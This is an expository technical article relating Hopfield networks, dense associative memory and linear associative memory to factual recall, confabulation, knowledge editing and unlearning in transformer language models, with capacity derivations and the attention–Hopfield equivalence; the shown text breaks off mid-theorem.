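# What associative memory theory predicts about recall, confabulation and editing in transformers

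## Transformers, facts and three kinds of associative memory

An associative memory is a system that stores items and returns one of them when given a related or partial cue. The term comes from psychology. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (Krotov, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who sees a picture of a strawberry and recalls its smell and taste. From the late 1960s onward, researchers developed mathematical models of such memories, at first to explain how networks of nerve cells might store anything. Interest in these models has revived because parts of the transformer, the neural network design behind most current large language models, perform very similar arithmetic.

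Language models store many facts, but a model may fail to produce a fact it has stored, or may state a false one with confidence. Trying to correct or delete a single fact can also disturb others. If a language model is an associative memory in some precise sense, the mathematics of such memories should predict some of these failures. But "associative memory" refers to at least three different mathematical objects, which lead to different predictions.

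### How a transformer continues a sentence

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next piece. For example, "The capital of Myanmar is" should be followed by "Naypyidaw", which replaced Yangon as the capital in the mid-2000s.

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for non-specialists, gives the usual vocabulary size as 50 to 200 thousand entries. Some models split "Myanmar" into several tokens, but treating it as one does no harm. Each token has its own vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and training gives similar vectors to tokens that occur in similar contexts. The model also adds information about each token's place in the sequence. At this stage the vector for "is" contains nothing about Myanmar.

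The vectors then pass through a stack of a dozen to more than a hundred blocks. Each block has two layers, an attention layer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP, also called a feed-forward network).

Attention moves information between positions. For every position the layer computes three vectors, a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, by multiplying the position's current vector by three learned matrices. It then takes the dot product of the query at position $t$ with each key, a number that grows as the two vectors line up. A function called the softmax turns these numbers into positive weights that sum to one, and the output is the weighted average of the values:

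$$o_t=\sum_{i\le t}\frac{\exp(k_i^\top q_t/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{j\le t}\exp(k_j^\top q_t/\sqrt{d_k})}\,v_i$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of a key. The sums stop at $t$ because, in models that generate text, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. So the vector at "Myanmar" can draw on "capital" but not on "is", while the vector at "is" can draw on the whole phrase. A layer runs several of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. The smallest GPT-2 model has 12 per layer.

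The MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a function that suppresses weak or negative entries, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. These layers contain about two thirds of a model's parameters. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe an idealised way for such a layer to supply a fact. In their example, the first matrix combines "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" into a single feature, meaning a direction in the vector space that represents one thing. The middle step lets the feature through only if it is strong enough, and a large weight in the second matrix links it to "in San Francisco". For the Myanmar sentence, an MLP layer would receive a vector that carries both "capital" and "Myanmar" and output one that points towards "Naypyidaw".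 An attention head in a later block could then carry this to the position of "is". This picture is a simplification, because features rarely correspond to single neurons and the weights in attention heads can supply facts too. How well it fits trained models has to be tested empirically.

Neither kind of layer replaces the vector it works on. Each adds its output to it, so the vector at a position is a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream:

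$$h^{(L)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(a^{(\ell)} + m^{(\ell)}\right)$$

where $h^{(0)}$ is the starting vector and $a^{(\ell)}$ and $m^{(\ell)}$ are what the attention heads and the MLP of block $\ell$ contribute. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets this out as a formal proposition and adds that the residual stream is the only channel through which the components communicate. Whatever the model retrieves about Myanmar therefore has to share one vector with everything else that the layers have written there.

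After the last block, the model compares the final vector at "is" with every token in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. It picks the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Even if the final vector doesn't match any token strongly, the model still produces one. It declines to answer only if training has made the words of a refusal probable at that point.

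### Facts in the context and facts in the weights

If the prompt were "Myanmar's government sits in Naypyidaw, the capital. The capital of Myanmar is", the model could complete it by attention alone, copying the name from the first sentence. This is memory for items in the context. If the prompt is only "The capital of Myanmar is", the name has to come from the weights, the numbers fixed by training. Facts held in the weights are called parametric memory.

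Attention and the MLP layers differ in how long they store information. While a model processes a text, it keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in the key-value cache, which is discarded when processing ends. The MLP weights stay the same from one conversation to the next. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, therefore treat attention as a short-term memory and the MLP layers as a long-term one.

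A transformer can store the same text in its activations or its weights. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares the two. In one condition, the model reads examples in its prompt and its weights do not change. In another, it trains on the same examples for a few steps and then answers without seeing them. The examples define invented words such as "brindlex", so the model cannot have learned their meanings in its original training.

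The source of an ordinary fact is harder to identify, because a familiar fact may be in both the weights and the context. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, therefore make the two conflict. Their prompts state that the capital of Poland is London and then ask for the capital of Poland. "Warsaw" must come from the weights, and "London" suggests that the model followed the context. A model that never learned about Warsaw would also answer "London", so as a control they also prompt each model for the fact without the false statement.

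*Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) distinguishes *contextual knowledge* from *parametric knowledge* by output alone. Contextual knowledge is whatever follows from the prompt, and parametric knowledge is everything else the model writes. This definition makes scoring easy and requires no assumption about storage, but it puts an invented capital in the same class as a remembered one. To explain why a model invents capitals, we need a narrower definition in which parametric memory includes only facts that the weights hold.

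A model's weights can also store conflicting answers to the same question. Augenstein (2026) calls this intra-memory conflict in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*. Myanmar's capital is a likely example, since decades of text name Rangoon or Yangon rather than the current capital, Naypyidaw.

### Recall, confabulation, editing and unlearning

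A model *encodes* a fact if it can reproduce it in conditions like those of training, and *recalls* the fact if it states it in answer to ordinary questions. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) test for each without access to the model's internals. To check encoding, they show the model a Wikipedia passage that breaks off just before the answer and have it complete the sentence, or they ask a direct question after the same passage. To check recall, they drop the passage and ask four questions, two wordings in the direction of the text (what is the capital of Myanmar?) and two in reverse (which country has Naypyidaw as its capital?).

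The model answers each question $q$ eight times, and $g(q)$ is the share of correct answers among those that a grader can mark as right or wrong. For a fact $f$ with encoding tasks $E_f$ and ordinary questions $Q_f$, the criteria are:

$$\text{encoded: } \exists\, q\in E_f,\; g(q)>0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{known: } \forall\, q\in Q_f,\; g(q)>0.5$$

One success is enough for encoding, while a single failure is enough to show that the model does not "know" the fact in their sense. The asymmetry is deliberate. A correct completion under favourable conditions is evidence that the fact is somewhere in the weights, whereas dependable knowledge should survive a change of wording or direction. The obvious worry is that a long passage lets a model guess the answer. To limit this, Calderon and colleagues chose facts that are hard to guess and allowed no step-by-step reasoning in the encoding test. The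 title's "empty shelves" are facts that a model does not encode, and its "lost keys" are facts that it encodes but cannot reach. (These keys have nothing to do with the key vectors of attention.)

A *confabulation* is a specific, confident and false factual answer given when the model did not retrieve the true fact. The term is narrower than "hallucination", which people also use for faulty reasoning and for misreadings of a document in the prompt. If a model is asked for the capital of Myanmar and answers "Vientiane", the capital of Laos, it has confabulated. "Yangon", the former capital of Myanmar, is a less clear case, because the model may have accurately recalled an old text. A refusal is not a confabulation, and neither is an improbable token that came up through random sampling.

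*Editing* changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to some question, usually because the facts have changed. Fouilhé and colleagues mention the men's football World Cup, which Argentina held from 2022 until Spain won the 2026 final. A user can correct an older model by putting the news in the prompt, but that lasts only as long as the prompt does, and an edit is supposed to be permanent. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language models, writes the aim as raising $p_\theta(x^*\mid q)$, the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives the wanted answer $x^*$ to the query $q$. The formula covers only $q$, so benchmarks for editing also check whether unrelated answers stay the same and whether the new fact carries over to questions that depend on it.

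*Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds chosen information, or so that it still holds the information but no longer states it. Jia and colleagues define a set of data to forget and a set to retain. The changed model's outputs should be far from the original's on the first set and close to them on the second. Because this criterion applies only to outputs, a model that still encodes a fact but has stopped stating it could satisfy it.

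Editing and unlearning are difficult for the same reason, which *Co-LMLM* (2026) describes as entanglement. The weights that store a fact also store much of the model's language ability, so there is no separate entry to overwrite or erase.

### Three objects with one name

The attractor network, popularly thought of as the oldest of the three, was described by John Hopfield in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982). Its state is a list of simple units, which a fixed rule updates repeatedly until nothing changes. Given a large enough part of a stored item, the network produces the whole. Krotov and colleagues compare the process to a ball rolling downhill in a landscape whose height is a quantity called energy, with stored items at the bottoms of valleys. A state to which the updates converge is an *attractor*, and the starting states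 that lead to it form its *basin*, so the network repairs a damaged copy of an item if the copy still falls inside the right basin. The network is called *auto-associative* because it returns a cleaned-up version of what it was given. The ball can also come to rest in a valley that matches no stored item, called a *spurious attractor*, and this behavior is the basis for a comparison with language models. Martin and Mani (2024), in *The recent Physics and Chemistry Nobel Prizes*, remark that Hopfield's model showed something similar to what people now call hallucination, but they offer no measurement in support. The comparison treats the whole transformer, rather than any one part of it, as the network, with the prompt as the starting state and the answer as the resting place. Krotov and colleagues point out that a ten-layer transformer differs in having to produce its output after ten steps,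 whether or not anything has settled.

The second kind is the modern Hopfield network, also known as dense associative memory. It keeps the landscape but uses a steeper energy function, which makes room for far more valleys. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (Ramsauer, Schäfl et al., 2020) constructs a version with continuous values whose update rule is the same computation as transformer attention. In an attention layer, the query is the cue, and the stored items are the keys that the layer computes from the context. For the prompt "The capital of Myanmar is", the keys come from those five words, which do not include Naypyidaw. The theory's results on storage and retrieval therefore apply to memory for the context, not directly to facts stored in the weights.

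*Associative Memory as the Core of Intelligence in Technology and Evolution* (Poggio, 2026) argues that transformers descend from older models that map one item to another, rather than from Hopfield networks. These older models include the binary memory of Willshaw and Longuet-Higgins (1969–70) and Teuvo Kohonen's linear memory of the 1970s. Attention matches a query against keys and returns values, which are different vectors, whereas Hopfield's original network only completes a pattern.

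Kohonen's model is the third object, the *linear associative memory*. It is *hetero-associative*: it maps a key to a different item, its value, in one direction only. It consists of one matrix, a sum of outer products of values and keys, and reading from it takes a single multiplication:

$$W=\sum_i v_i k_i^\top, \qquad W k_j = v_j\,(k_j^\top k_j) + \sum_{i\ne j} v_i\,(k_i^\top k_j)$$

If the matrix holds two pairs, Myanmar with Naypyidaw and Laos with Vientiane, and the keys have length one and a dot product of 0.1, then the key for Myanmar returns the vector for Naypyidaw plus a tenth of the vector for Vientiane. That extra tenth is *interference*, the error that other stored items add when one item is retrieved. It vanishes only if the keys are at right angles to each other, and a space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ such directions. Beckmann and Queloz describe the same trade-off for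 features in language models under the name *superposition*, where a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap a little, but the overlap causes interference.

A linear memory returns a mixture of its stored values, weighted by how much each key overlaps with the cue, even when the cue matches none of the keys. It has no energy landscape, and so no valleys for a cue to settle into. Researchers use this kind of memory, or versions with a non-linear step between keys and values, to model MLP layers, which makes it the kind relevant to parametric memory. The editing methods ROME and MEMIT are also based on it. They treat the MLP layers in the middle of a model as stores of key-value pairs and rewrite their weights accordingly.

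A theorem about one of the three kinds of associative memory does not hold for another just because the two share a mathematical form. Poggio writes attention and the MLP as the same kind of operation, except that attention takes its keys from the current input while the MLP's keys are fixed in training. But a proof of how many items attention can tell apart does not establish how many facts an MLP holds. Similarly, explaining confabulation by spurious attractors requires a process that runs until it settles, which a single matrix multiplication does not do. For each failure of a language model, one therefore has to ask which of the three kinds supports each prediction about recall, confabulation and editing.

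## The Hopfield network, its capacity and its spurious attractors

Since Hopfield described his network in 1982, physicists and mathematicians have worked out how many items it can hold, when retrieval fails and what its false memories consist of.

### The network and its energy

The network has $d$ units, each in state $s_i=+1$ or $s_i=-1$. (Hopfield's own units took the values 0 and 1, but ±1 makes the algebra easier.) A stored item, or pattern, is one setting of all the units, such as a black-and-white picture with $d$ pixels. To store $p$ patterns $x^{1},\dots,x^{p}$, one sets the weight between units $i$ and $j$ to

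$$W_{ij}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{\mu=1}^{p}x_i^{\mu}x_j^{\mu},\qquad W_{ii}=0$$

Two units therefore get a positive weight if they agree in most of the patterns and a negative one if they mostly differ. This is Hebb's rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that connections between nerve cells strengthen when the cells are active together. The matrix is a linear associative memory in which each pattern is both key and value, apart from the zeros on the diagonal and the factor $1/d$.

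The difference lies in how the network reads the matrix. It starts with its units set to the cue, then picks one unit at a time and applies

$$s_i\leftarrow\operatorname{sign}(h_i),\qquad h_i=\sum_j W_{ij}s_j$$

until no unit changes. *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* explains what this adds. Given a cue that is 60% one stored stimulus and 40% another, a linear memory returns the two outputs mixed in the same proportions. Hopfield's network will very probably return the first one alone.

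*Machine learning with neural networks* (2019), a set of lecture notes, describes a network of four units that stores the single pattern $(1,-1,-1,1)$. If the cue is $(-1,-1,-1,1)$, with one wrong bit, the network restores the pattern. If the cue is $(-1,1,-1,-1)$, with three wrong bits, it settles on a second, spurious attractor, $(-1,1,1,-1)$, which is the stored pattern with every sign reversed.

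To show that the updates always come to an end, Hopfield defined the energy

$$E(s)=-\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}s_is_j$$

Suppose unit $i$ flips from $s_i$ to $-s_i$. Only the energy terms that contain $s_i$ change, and because $W_{ij}=W_{ji}$, the energy changes by $\Delta E=2s_ih_i$. A unit flips only when $h_i$ has the opposite sign to $s_i$, so every flip lowers the energy. There are only $2^d$ states, so the network must stop at a state whose energy no single flip can lower. The proof needs symmetric weights. When Hopfield tried random asymmetric weights in networks of 30 units, most runs still reached a stable state, but a few entered a short cycle or wandered among similar states.

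Nothing in the proof requires the stopping point to be a stored pattern.

### How many patterns fit

Start the network exactly on the stored pattern $x^\nu$. The input to unit $i$ splits into two parts:

$$h_i=\left(1-\frac1d\right)x_i^{\nu}+\frac1d\sum_{\mu\neq\nu}\sum_{j\neq i}x_i^{\mu}x_j^{\mu}x_j^{\nu}$$

The first part is the signal. It has the correct sign and a size of almost exactly 1. The second is interference from the other patterns. If every bit of every pattern is an independent coin toss, the interference is a sum of $(d-1)(p-1)$ random terms, each $+1$ or $-1$, divided by $d$. Its mean is zero and its standard deviation is about $\sqrt{p/d}$. The unit flips wrongly when the interference opposes the signal and is larger than 1. With many terms the sum follows a bell curve, so this happens with probability

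$$P=\tfrac12\left[1-\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d}{2p}}\right)\right]$$

where erf is the standard error function. Take 1000 units and 100 patterns. The standard deviation is 0.316, so an error requires interference more than three standard deviations from zero. The formula gives 0.078%, or 0.074% if one counts only the 99 patterns that actually interfere. That is less than one wrong bit in the whole pattern, and if errors at different bits are roughly independent, nearly half of the patterns survive the first update untouched.

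But the formula covers only one update, and each wrong bit alters the input to all the other units. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, calculated where the process ends, using methods from the physics of disordered magnets. They describe the final state by its *overlap* with the stored pattern, $m=\frac1d\sum_i s_ix_i^\nu$, which is 1 for a perfect match, about 0 for an unrelated state and $-1$ for the reversed pattern. The share of wrong bits is $(1-m)/2$. In a large network the overlap has to satisfy

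$$m=\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{2r\,p/d}}\right)$$

where $r$ measures how much the errors have amplified the interference. Putting $m=1$ and $r=1$ on the right-hand side recovers the one-update formula. The full equation, with $r$ itself depending on $m$, has a solution close to $m=1$ as long as the load $p/d$ is below about 0.138. At that limit roughly 1.5% of the bits are wrong. Just above it the solution disappears, and only $m=0$ remains.

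Retrieval breaks down abruptly, and the error rate after one update gives little indication of it. With 150 patterns in 1000 units, the one-update formula predicts that only 0.5% of bits will flip, but those errors produce more errors and the state drifts away from the pattern. Hopfield had estimated the limit at about $0.15d$ from simulations. In his simulations with 15 patterns in 100 units, about half of the patterns settled into states with fewer than five errors, and the rest ended up in quite different states. The calculation by Amit and colleagues uses the replica method, which is not mathematically rigorous, though later proofs have confirmed parts of the result.

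Retrieving patterns without a single wrong bit requires storing far fewer of them. The expected number of wrong bits in a pattern is roughly $d\,e^{-d/2p}$, which goes to zero in large networks only if $p$ stays below $d/(2\ln d)$. If all $p$ patterns must be retrieved without error, there are about $p$ times as many chances of an error, and the limit halves. *The capacity of the Hopfield associative memory* (1987) derives both limits rigorously. They hold as $d$ goes to infinity, so the last column below gives only rough magnitudes.

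| Criterion | Largest $p$ | For $d=1000$ |
|---|---|---|
| About 1.5% of bits may be wrong | $0.138\,d$ | 138 |
| Most patterns exactly right | $d/(2\ln d)$ | 72 |
| Every pattern exactly right | $d/(4\ln d)$ | 36 |

Ramsauer and colleagues also cite a capacity of $d$ patterns without errors, for uncorrelated patterns. Orthogonal patterns do not interfere with each other, but storing a full set of $d$ of them turns the weight matrix, with its diagonal included, into the identity matrix. Every possible state is then stable, so the network cannot correct a damaged cue. A useful measure of capacity therefore has to require that the network recover stored patterns from damaged cues. *Convergence Results in an Associative Memory Model* (Komlos and Paturi, 1988) proves that when fewer than $d/(4\log d)$ patterns are stored, each one attracts all cues that differ from it in up to some fixed fraction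 of the bits, whichever bits those are.

These results all assume random patterns, but real data are not random. *Spiking representation learning for associative memories* (Ravichandran, Lansner and Herman, 2024) points out that the overlapping patterns typical of real datasets increase interference and create spurious memories. Hopfield had tested a simple case of overlap by storing eight patterns in a network of 100 units and making two of the patterns similar. When the two differed in 30 bits, both were usually stable. When they differed in 20, the network usually kept two separate attractors, but these were slightly displaced from the stored patterns. When they differed in 10, the two often fused into one.

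### What the false memories are

A *spurious attractor* is a state in which every unit already has the sign of its input, $s_i=\operatorname{sign}(h_i)$, but that is neither a stored pattern nor the slightly inaccurate version of one that the network reaches when it stores many patterns relative to its number of units. There are three main kinds.

The simplest spurious attractor is the reversed pattern from the four-unit example. Changing all the signs in a state leaves $E$ unchanged, since each term contains a product of two units. A reversed pattern is therefore stable whenever the original is.

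Mixtures are more interesting. In a mixture of three patterns, each unit takes the value that most of the three have at that position:

$$s_i=\operatorname{sign}(x_i^{1}+x_i^{2}+x_i^{3})$$

The first pattern disagrees with this state only where the second and third patterns both differ from the first, which for random patterns is a quarter of the positions. It agrees at the other three quarters, so the overlap is $\frac34-\frac14=\frac12$. The same holds for the second and third patterns. The input to each unit is then $\frac12(x_i^1+x_i^2+x_i^3)$ plus interference. Without the interference, this input has the same sign as $s_i$, so the mixture is stable.

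A mixture of an even number of patterns isn't an attractor, because the patterns tie at some positions. With two patterns, half of the positions have one $+1$ and one $-1$. *Multitasking network with fast noise* (2013) describes these even mixtures as saddle points of the energy, from which the network can still move downhill.

A mixture can contain its patterns in equal or unequal shares, and *Mixed memories in Hopfield networks* (Gayrard, 2025) gives an explicit construction for both. One example mixes five patterns, two with overlap $\frac12$ and three with overlap $\frac14$. Each unit takes the value of the first two patterns where they agree, and the majority value of the other three where they disagree. Equal mixtures of five patterns have an overlap of $\frac38$ with each, and those of seven have $\frac{5}{16}$, so larger mixtures resemble each of their components less.

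Mixtures are stable only in a lightly loaded network. At most positions in a three-pattern mixture the signal is $\frac12$ rather than 1, so the mixture should tolerate only about a quarter as much noise variance as a stored pattern. A quarter of the stored patterns' load limit of 0.138 is roughly 0.035, and Amit and colleagues calculated that three-pattern mixtures become stable below a load of 0.03. Larger mixtures need even lower loads. A network of 1000 units with 20 stored patterns, a load of 0.02, has 20 reversed patterns and, counting all choices of sign, 9120 three-pattern mixtures.

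Mixtures can be stable even when the network stores few enough patterns to retrieve each one exactly. Gayrard proves that any given mixture from her construction is stable in a large enough network when $p$ is below a constant times $d/\log d$. The constant depends on the mixture, but the growth rate is the same as for exact storage of the patterns. She conjectures that her construction yields all the local minima that overlap with a limited number of patterns.

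The third kind, *spin-glass states*, is named after disordered magnets with similar energy landscapes. These states have no substantial overlap with any stored pattern, only tiny chance overlaps with most of them. According to Amit and colleagues, they exist at every load. At loads below 0.051, the stored patterns have the lowest energy. Between 0.051 and 0.138, some spin-glass states have lower energy, but a cue close to a stored pattern still leads to that pattern, because energy barriers proportional to $d$ separate it from the spin-glass states. A low-energy state is therefore not necessarily a stored pattern. Mixtures are easier to distinguish from stored patterns by energy when the load is small. A stored pattern then has an energy of $-0.5$ per unit, a three-pattern mixture has $-0.375$, and equal mixtures of more and more patterns approach $-0.318$.

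Changing the units or the update rule can remove some of these states. One way is to make the updates slightly random, with a "temperature" that sets how often a unit goes against its input. With few patterns stored, the patterns remain stable up to a temperature of 1, but *Spin-glass models of neural networks* (1985) finds that mixtures are stable only below 0.46, so temperatures between the two remove the mixtures and keep the patterns. Interference between patterns at higher loads has a similar effect. *Disappearance of Spurious States in Analog Associative Memories* shows that equal mixtures are almost never stable if units respond in proportion to their input above a threshold instead of switching between two values. Other remedies include steeper energy functions and "unlearning" procedures.

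How often the network ends in a false state depends on the cue. Hopfield stored five patterns in a network of 30 units and started it from random states. About 85% of runs ended in a stored pattern or its reverse, 5% ended very near one, and 10% ended in stable states "of no obvious meaning". When he started from copies of stored patterns with up to five bits changed, the network reached the nearest pattern more than 90% of the time, but with 12 bits changed, this fell to about 20%.

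In this form the network has no state that indicates an unfamiliar cue. Hopfield noticed that if his 0/1 units need a stronger input to switch on, the state with every unit off becomes an attractor for cues that do not resemble any stored pattern. He interpreted this state as recognition that the cue is unfamiliar.

### Two ways to overload a memory

Hebb's rule gives every pattern the same weight, however long ago it was stored. Each new pattern interferes slightly with all the others, so once the network exceeds its capacity, it loses old and new patterns alike. When Hopfield stored 500 patterns in a network of 100 units, he found that none of them was stable.

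The alternative is to limit the size of the weights. Hopfield tried this in the same paper, allowing each weight only whole numbers from $-3$ to $3$. Storing a pattern moves every weight up or down by one. If a weight is already at 3, a further increase has no effect, while a decrease takes it to 2. After many steps, a weight's value depends mainly on the latest changes. The network kept its recent patterns, with slightly more noise, and lost the old ones.

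Parisi (1986), in *A memory which forgets*, analysed a network with bounded weights and found that, with the right parameters, it never enters the "total confusion" of an overloaded Hopfield network. In the same year, Nadal and colleagues called such networks palimpsests, after manuscripts that scribes scraped clean and wrote over. Marinari (2019), in *Forgetting memories and their attractiveness*, found in simulations of Parisi's network that a pattern's basin of attraction shrinks exponentially with the pattern's age, so an older pattern needs a more accurate cue even while it is still stable.

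As more items are added to the original network, recall fails for all of them at about the same load, regardless of their age. In a palimpsest, the newest items remain retrievable and errors concentrate among the oldest.

### Signs of a spurious-attractor error

A memory can return a wrong answer without any spurious attractors, for example because interference has corrupted a few bits or someone stored a falsehood. If a spurious attractor is responsible, the theory predicts the following.

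- Small changes to the cue do not change the error. All cues in the same basin lead to the same false state, and that state, used as a cue, returns itself. In a linear memory the output shifts whenever the cue does. Stability is weak evidence on its own, since a correctly stored item is stable too, and so is a stored falsehood.
- The false answer resembles several stored items at once. A three-pattern mixture agrees with each of its components at 75% of positions, where chance would give 50%. Spin-glass states are the exception, and without this resemblance they are hard to distinguish from other kinds of failure.
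- The true item may still be in the memory. Mixtures exist at loads where the stored patterns are stable as well, so a cue closer to the true item should retrieve it.
- Errors become more common as the load rises. The number of possible three-pattern mixtures grows roughly as $p^3$, and interference grows as $\sqrt p$. In Hopfield's network, though, the mixtures themselves lose their stability at a load of about 0.03. Beyond that point, a rising error rate should come with answers that look less and less like blends of stored items.

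## Modern Hopfield networks and the equivalence with attention

Hopfield's original network has a small capacity because the correct pattern does not stand out enough from the others. Apart from constants, its energy is a sum over the stored patterns of their squared dot products with the state:

$$E(s)=-\frac{1}{2d}\sum_{\mu=1}^{p}(x^{\mu}\cdot s)^2$$

If the state matches one pattern exactly, its dot product with that pattern is $d$, while its dot product with an unrelated random pattern is typically about $\sqrt d$ in magnitude. In a network of 100 units, these are 100 and 10. Squaring gives 10,000 and 100, so a hundred unrelated patterns contribute as much to the energy as the correct one. Cubing would give 1,000,000 and 1,000, so it would take roughly a thousand unrelated patterns to match the correct one. According to Krotov and colleagues, capacity increases as the energy peaks more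 sharply around the memories.

### Steeper energy functions

Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, replaced the square with a general function $F$:

$$E(s)=-\sum_{\mu=1}^{p}F(x^{\mu}\cdot s)$$

Each unit takes whichever of its two values gives the lower energy. With $F(x)=x^2$ this is the original network. With $F(x)=x^n$, flipping one unit of a stored pattern raises the energy by about $2nd^{\,n-1}$ on average. The other patterns add noise to this gap, with a variance of about $4n^2(2n-3)!!\,p\,d^{\,n-1}$, where $(2n-3)!!$ is the product of the odd numbers up to $2n-3$. The ratio of the gap to the standard deviation is therefore

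$$\sqrt{\frac{d^{\,n-1}}{p\,(2n-3)!!}}$$

This ratio stays constant if $p$ grows in proportion to $d^{\,n-1}$, so that is how the capacity grows if a small share of wrong bits is acceptable. To retrieve a typical pattern with no wrong bits at all, the limit is

$$p\approx\frac{d^{\,n-1}}{2(2n-3)!!\,\ln d}$$

For 1000 units, the formula gives 72 patterns for $n=2$, about 24,000 for $n=3$ and 4.8 million for $n=4$. Krotov and Hopfield estimated this capacity by comparing signal with noise. Demircigil, Heusel and colleagues proved the formula for a closely related network in *On a model of associative memory with huge storage capacity* (2017).

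The smallest network in Krotov and Hopfield's paper stores more patterns than it has units. Its three units, $x$, $y$ and $z$, store the four rows of the truth table for "exclusive or", in which $z$ is $+1$ only if $x$ and $y$ differ. With $n=2$ all eight states have the same energy, so the network has stored nothing. With $n=3$ the four stored states have an energy of $-24$ and the other four $+24$, so the network can fill in $z$ given $x$ and $y$. But it cannot repair a wrong bit, because any state with one wrong bit is equally close to three stored patterns.

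Demircigil and colleagues then took $F(x)=e^x$. They proved that the network can hold $e^{\alpha d}$ random patterns, all of them stable, for any $\alpha$ below $\frac12\ln 2$. That is almost $2^{d/2}$ patterns. Correcting damaged cues requires a lower load. If a fraction $\varrho$ of a cue's bits, chosen at random, are wrong, a single update of each unit restores the pattern with a probability that approaches one in large networks, provided that

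$$\alpha<\tfrac12 I(1-2\varrho),\qquad I(x)=\tfrac12\big[(1+x)\ln(1+x)+(1-x)\ln(1-x)\big]$$

With $d=100$, the limit is about $10^{15}$ patterns for perfect cues, $10^{8}$ for cues with 10% of their bits wrong, and 700 for cues with 25% wrong. These figures are rough because the theorem applies as $d$ goes to infinity. The limit also depends on whether every pattern must be retrievable or only a typical one, and *The Exponential Capacity of Dense Associative Memories* (2023) defines a separate threshold for each.

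The formula for a steeper energy uses a list of the stored patterns, which grows with each new one, whereas the original network merges all its patterns into one matrix of $d^2$ weights. The capacity of a dense memory is the number of listed patterns it can distinguish, so a high capacity does not mean the patterns have been compressed. Dehghani (2026), in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, cautions that an exponential number of stable states does not mean that a network has written an exponentially large dataset into about $d^2$ numbers.

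### From the energy to the attention formula

The networks described so far have binary units, while a transformer works with vectors of real numbers. Ramsauer and colleagues carried the exponential energy over to continuous states by taking its logarithm and adding a quadratic term that keeps the state from growing without limit. For $N$ stored patterns $x_1,\dots,x_N$, which form the columns of a matrix $X$, and a state $\xi$, the energy is

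$$E(\xi)=\tfrac12\,\xi^\top\xi-\frac1\beta\log\sum_{i=1}^{N}\exp(\beta\,x_i^\top\xi)+\text{const}$$

The second term, without its minus sign, is the log-sum-exp function, a smooth version of the maximum. This function is close to the largest dot product $x_i^\top\xi$ when $\beta$ is large, but all the patterns affect it when $\beta$ is small.

The update rule comes from a method called the concave-convex procedure. The quadratic term is convex and the term with the minus sign is concave. A concave function never rises above its tangent, so replacing the concave term with its tangent at the current state $\xi_t$ gives an upper bound on the energy that touches it at $\xi_t$. The gradient of the log-sum-exp function is $X\,\text{softmax}(\beta X^\top\xi)$, so the bound is

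$$E(\xi)\le\tfrac12\,\xi^\top\xi-\xi^\top X\,\text{softmax}(\beta X^\top\xi_t)+\text{const}$$

Setting the derivative of the right-hand side to zero gives its minimum:

$$\xi^{\text{new}}=X\,\text{softmax}(\beta X^\top\xi_t)$$

The bound is no higher at this new state than at $\xi_t$, where it equals the energy, so the update never raises the energy.

Suppose the stored patterns are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the cue is $(0.8,\,0.2)$ and $\beta=10$. The two dot products, multiplied by $\beta$, are 8 and 2. The softmax turns them into weights of 0.9975 and 0.0025, and the new state is $(0.9975,\,0.0025)$, which is almost exactly the first pattern.

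To turn this into attention, let $r$ be the vector at the querying position and $y_i$ the vector at position $i$ in the context. The terms correspond as follows.

| Hopfield network | Attention head |
|---|---|
| state $\xi$ | query $q=W_Q^\top r$ |
| stored pattern $x_i$ | key $k_i=W_K^\top y_i$ |
| $\beta$ | $1/\sqrt{d_k}$ |
| $\text{softmax}(\beta X^\top\xi)$ | attention weights |
| new state $\xi^{\text{new}}$ | weighted average of the keys |
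| new state times a further matrix $W_V$ | weighted average of the values |

If the rows of $Q$ and $K$ are the queries and keys, the Hopfield update is $\text{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d_k})K$. Multiplying it on the right by $W_V$ gives the attention formula, $\text{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d_k})V$, where $V=KW_V$.

In this derivation, each value is a linear function of its key. A transformer instead computes its values directly from the $y_i$ with a separate matrix, and Ramsauer and colleagues make this substitution in a single clause. In the smallest GPT-2 model, each attention head reduces a 768-number vector to a 64-number key. A value computed from the key could use only those 64 numbers, whereas the values a transformer computes can carry information that the key leaves out.

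### What the theorems guarantee

Ramsauer and colleagues prove four main results about the continuous network.

The convergence result holds for any set of patterns. Repeating the update makes the energy converge and moves the state toward stationary points of the energy. Such a point may be a local minimum or a saddle point, and it need not be near a stored pattern.

For capacity, they count a pattern as stored if a sphere around it contains exactly one fixed point, every state in the sphere converges to that point, and the spheres of different patterns do not overlap. They assume random patterns on a sphere of radius $K\sqrt{d-1}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the network can then store at least

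$$N=\sqrt{\delta}\;c^{(d-1)/4}$$

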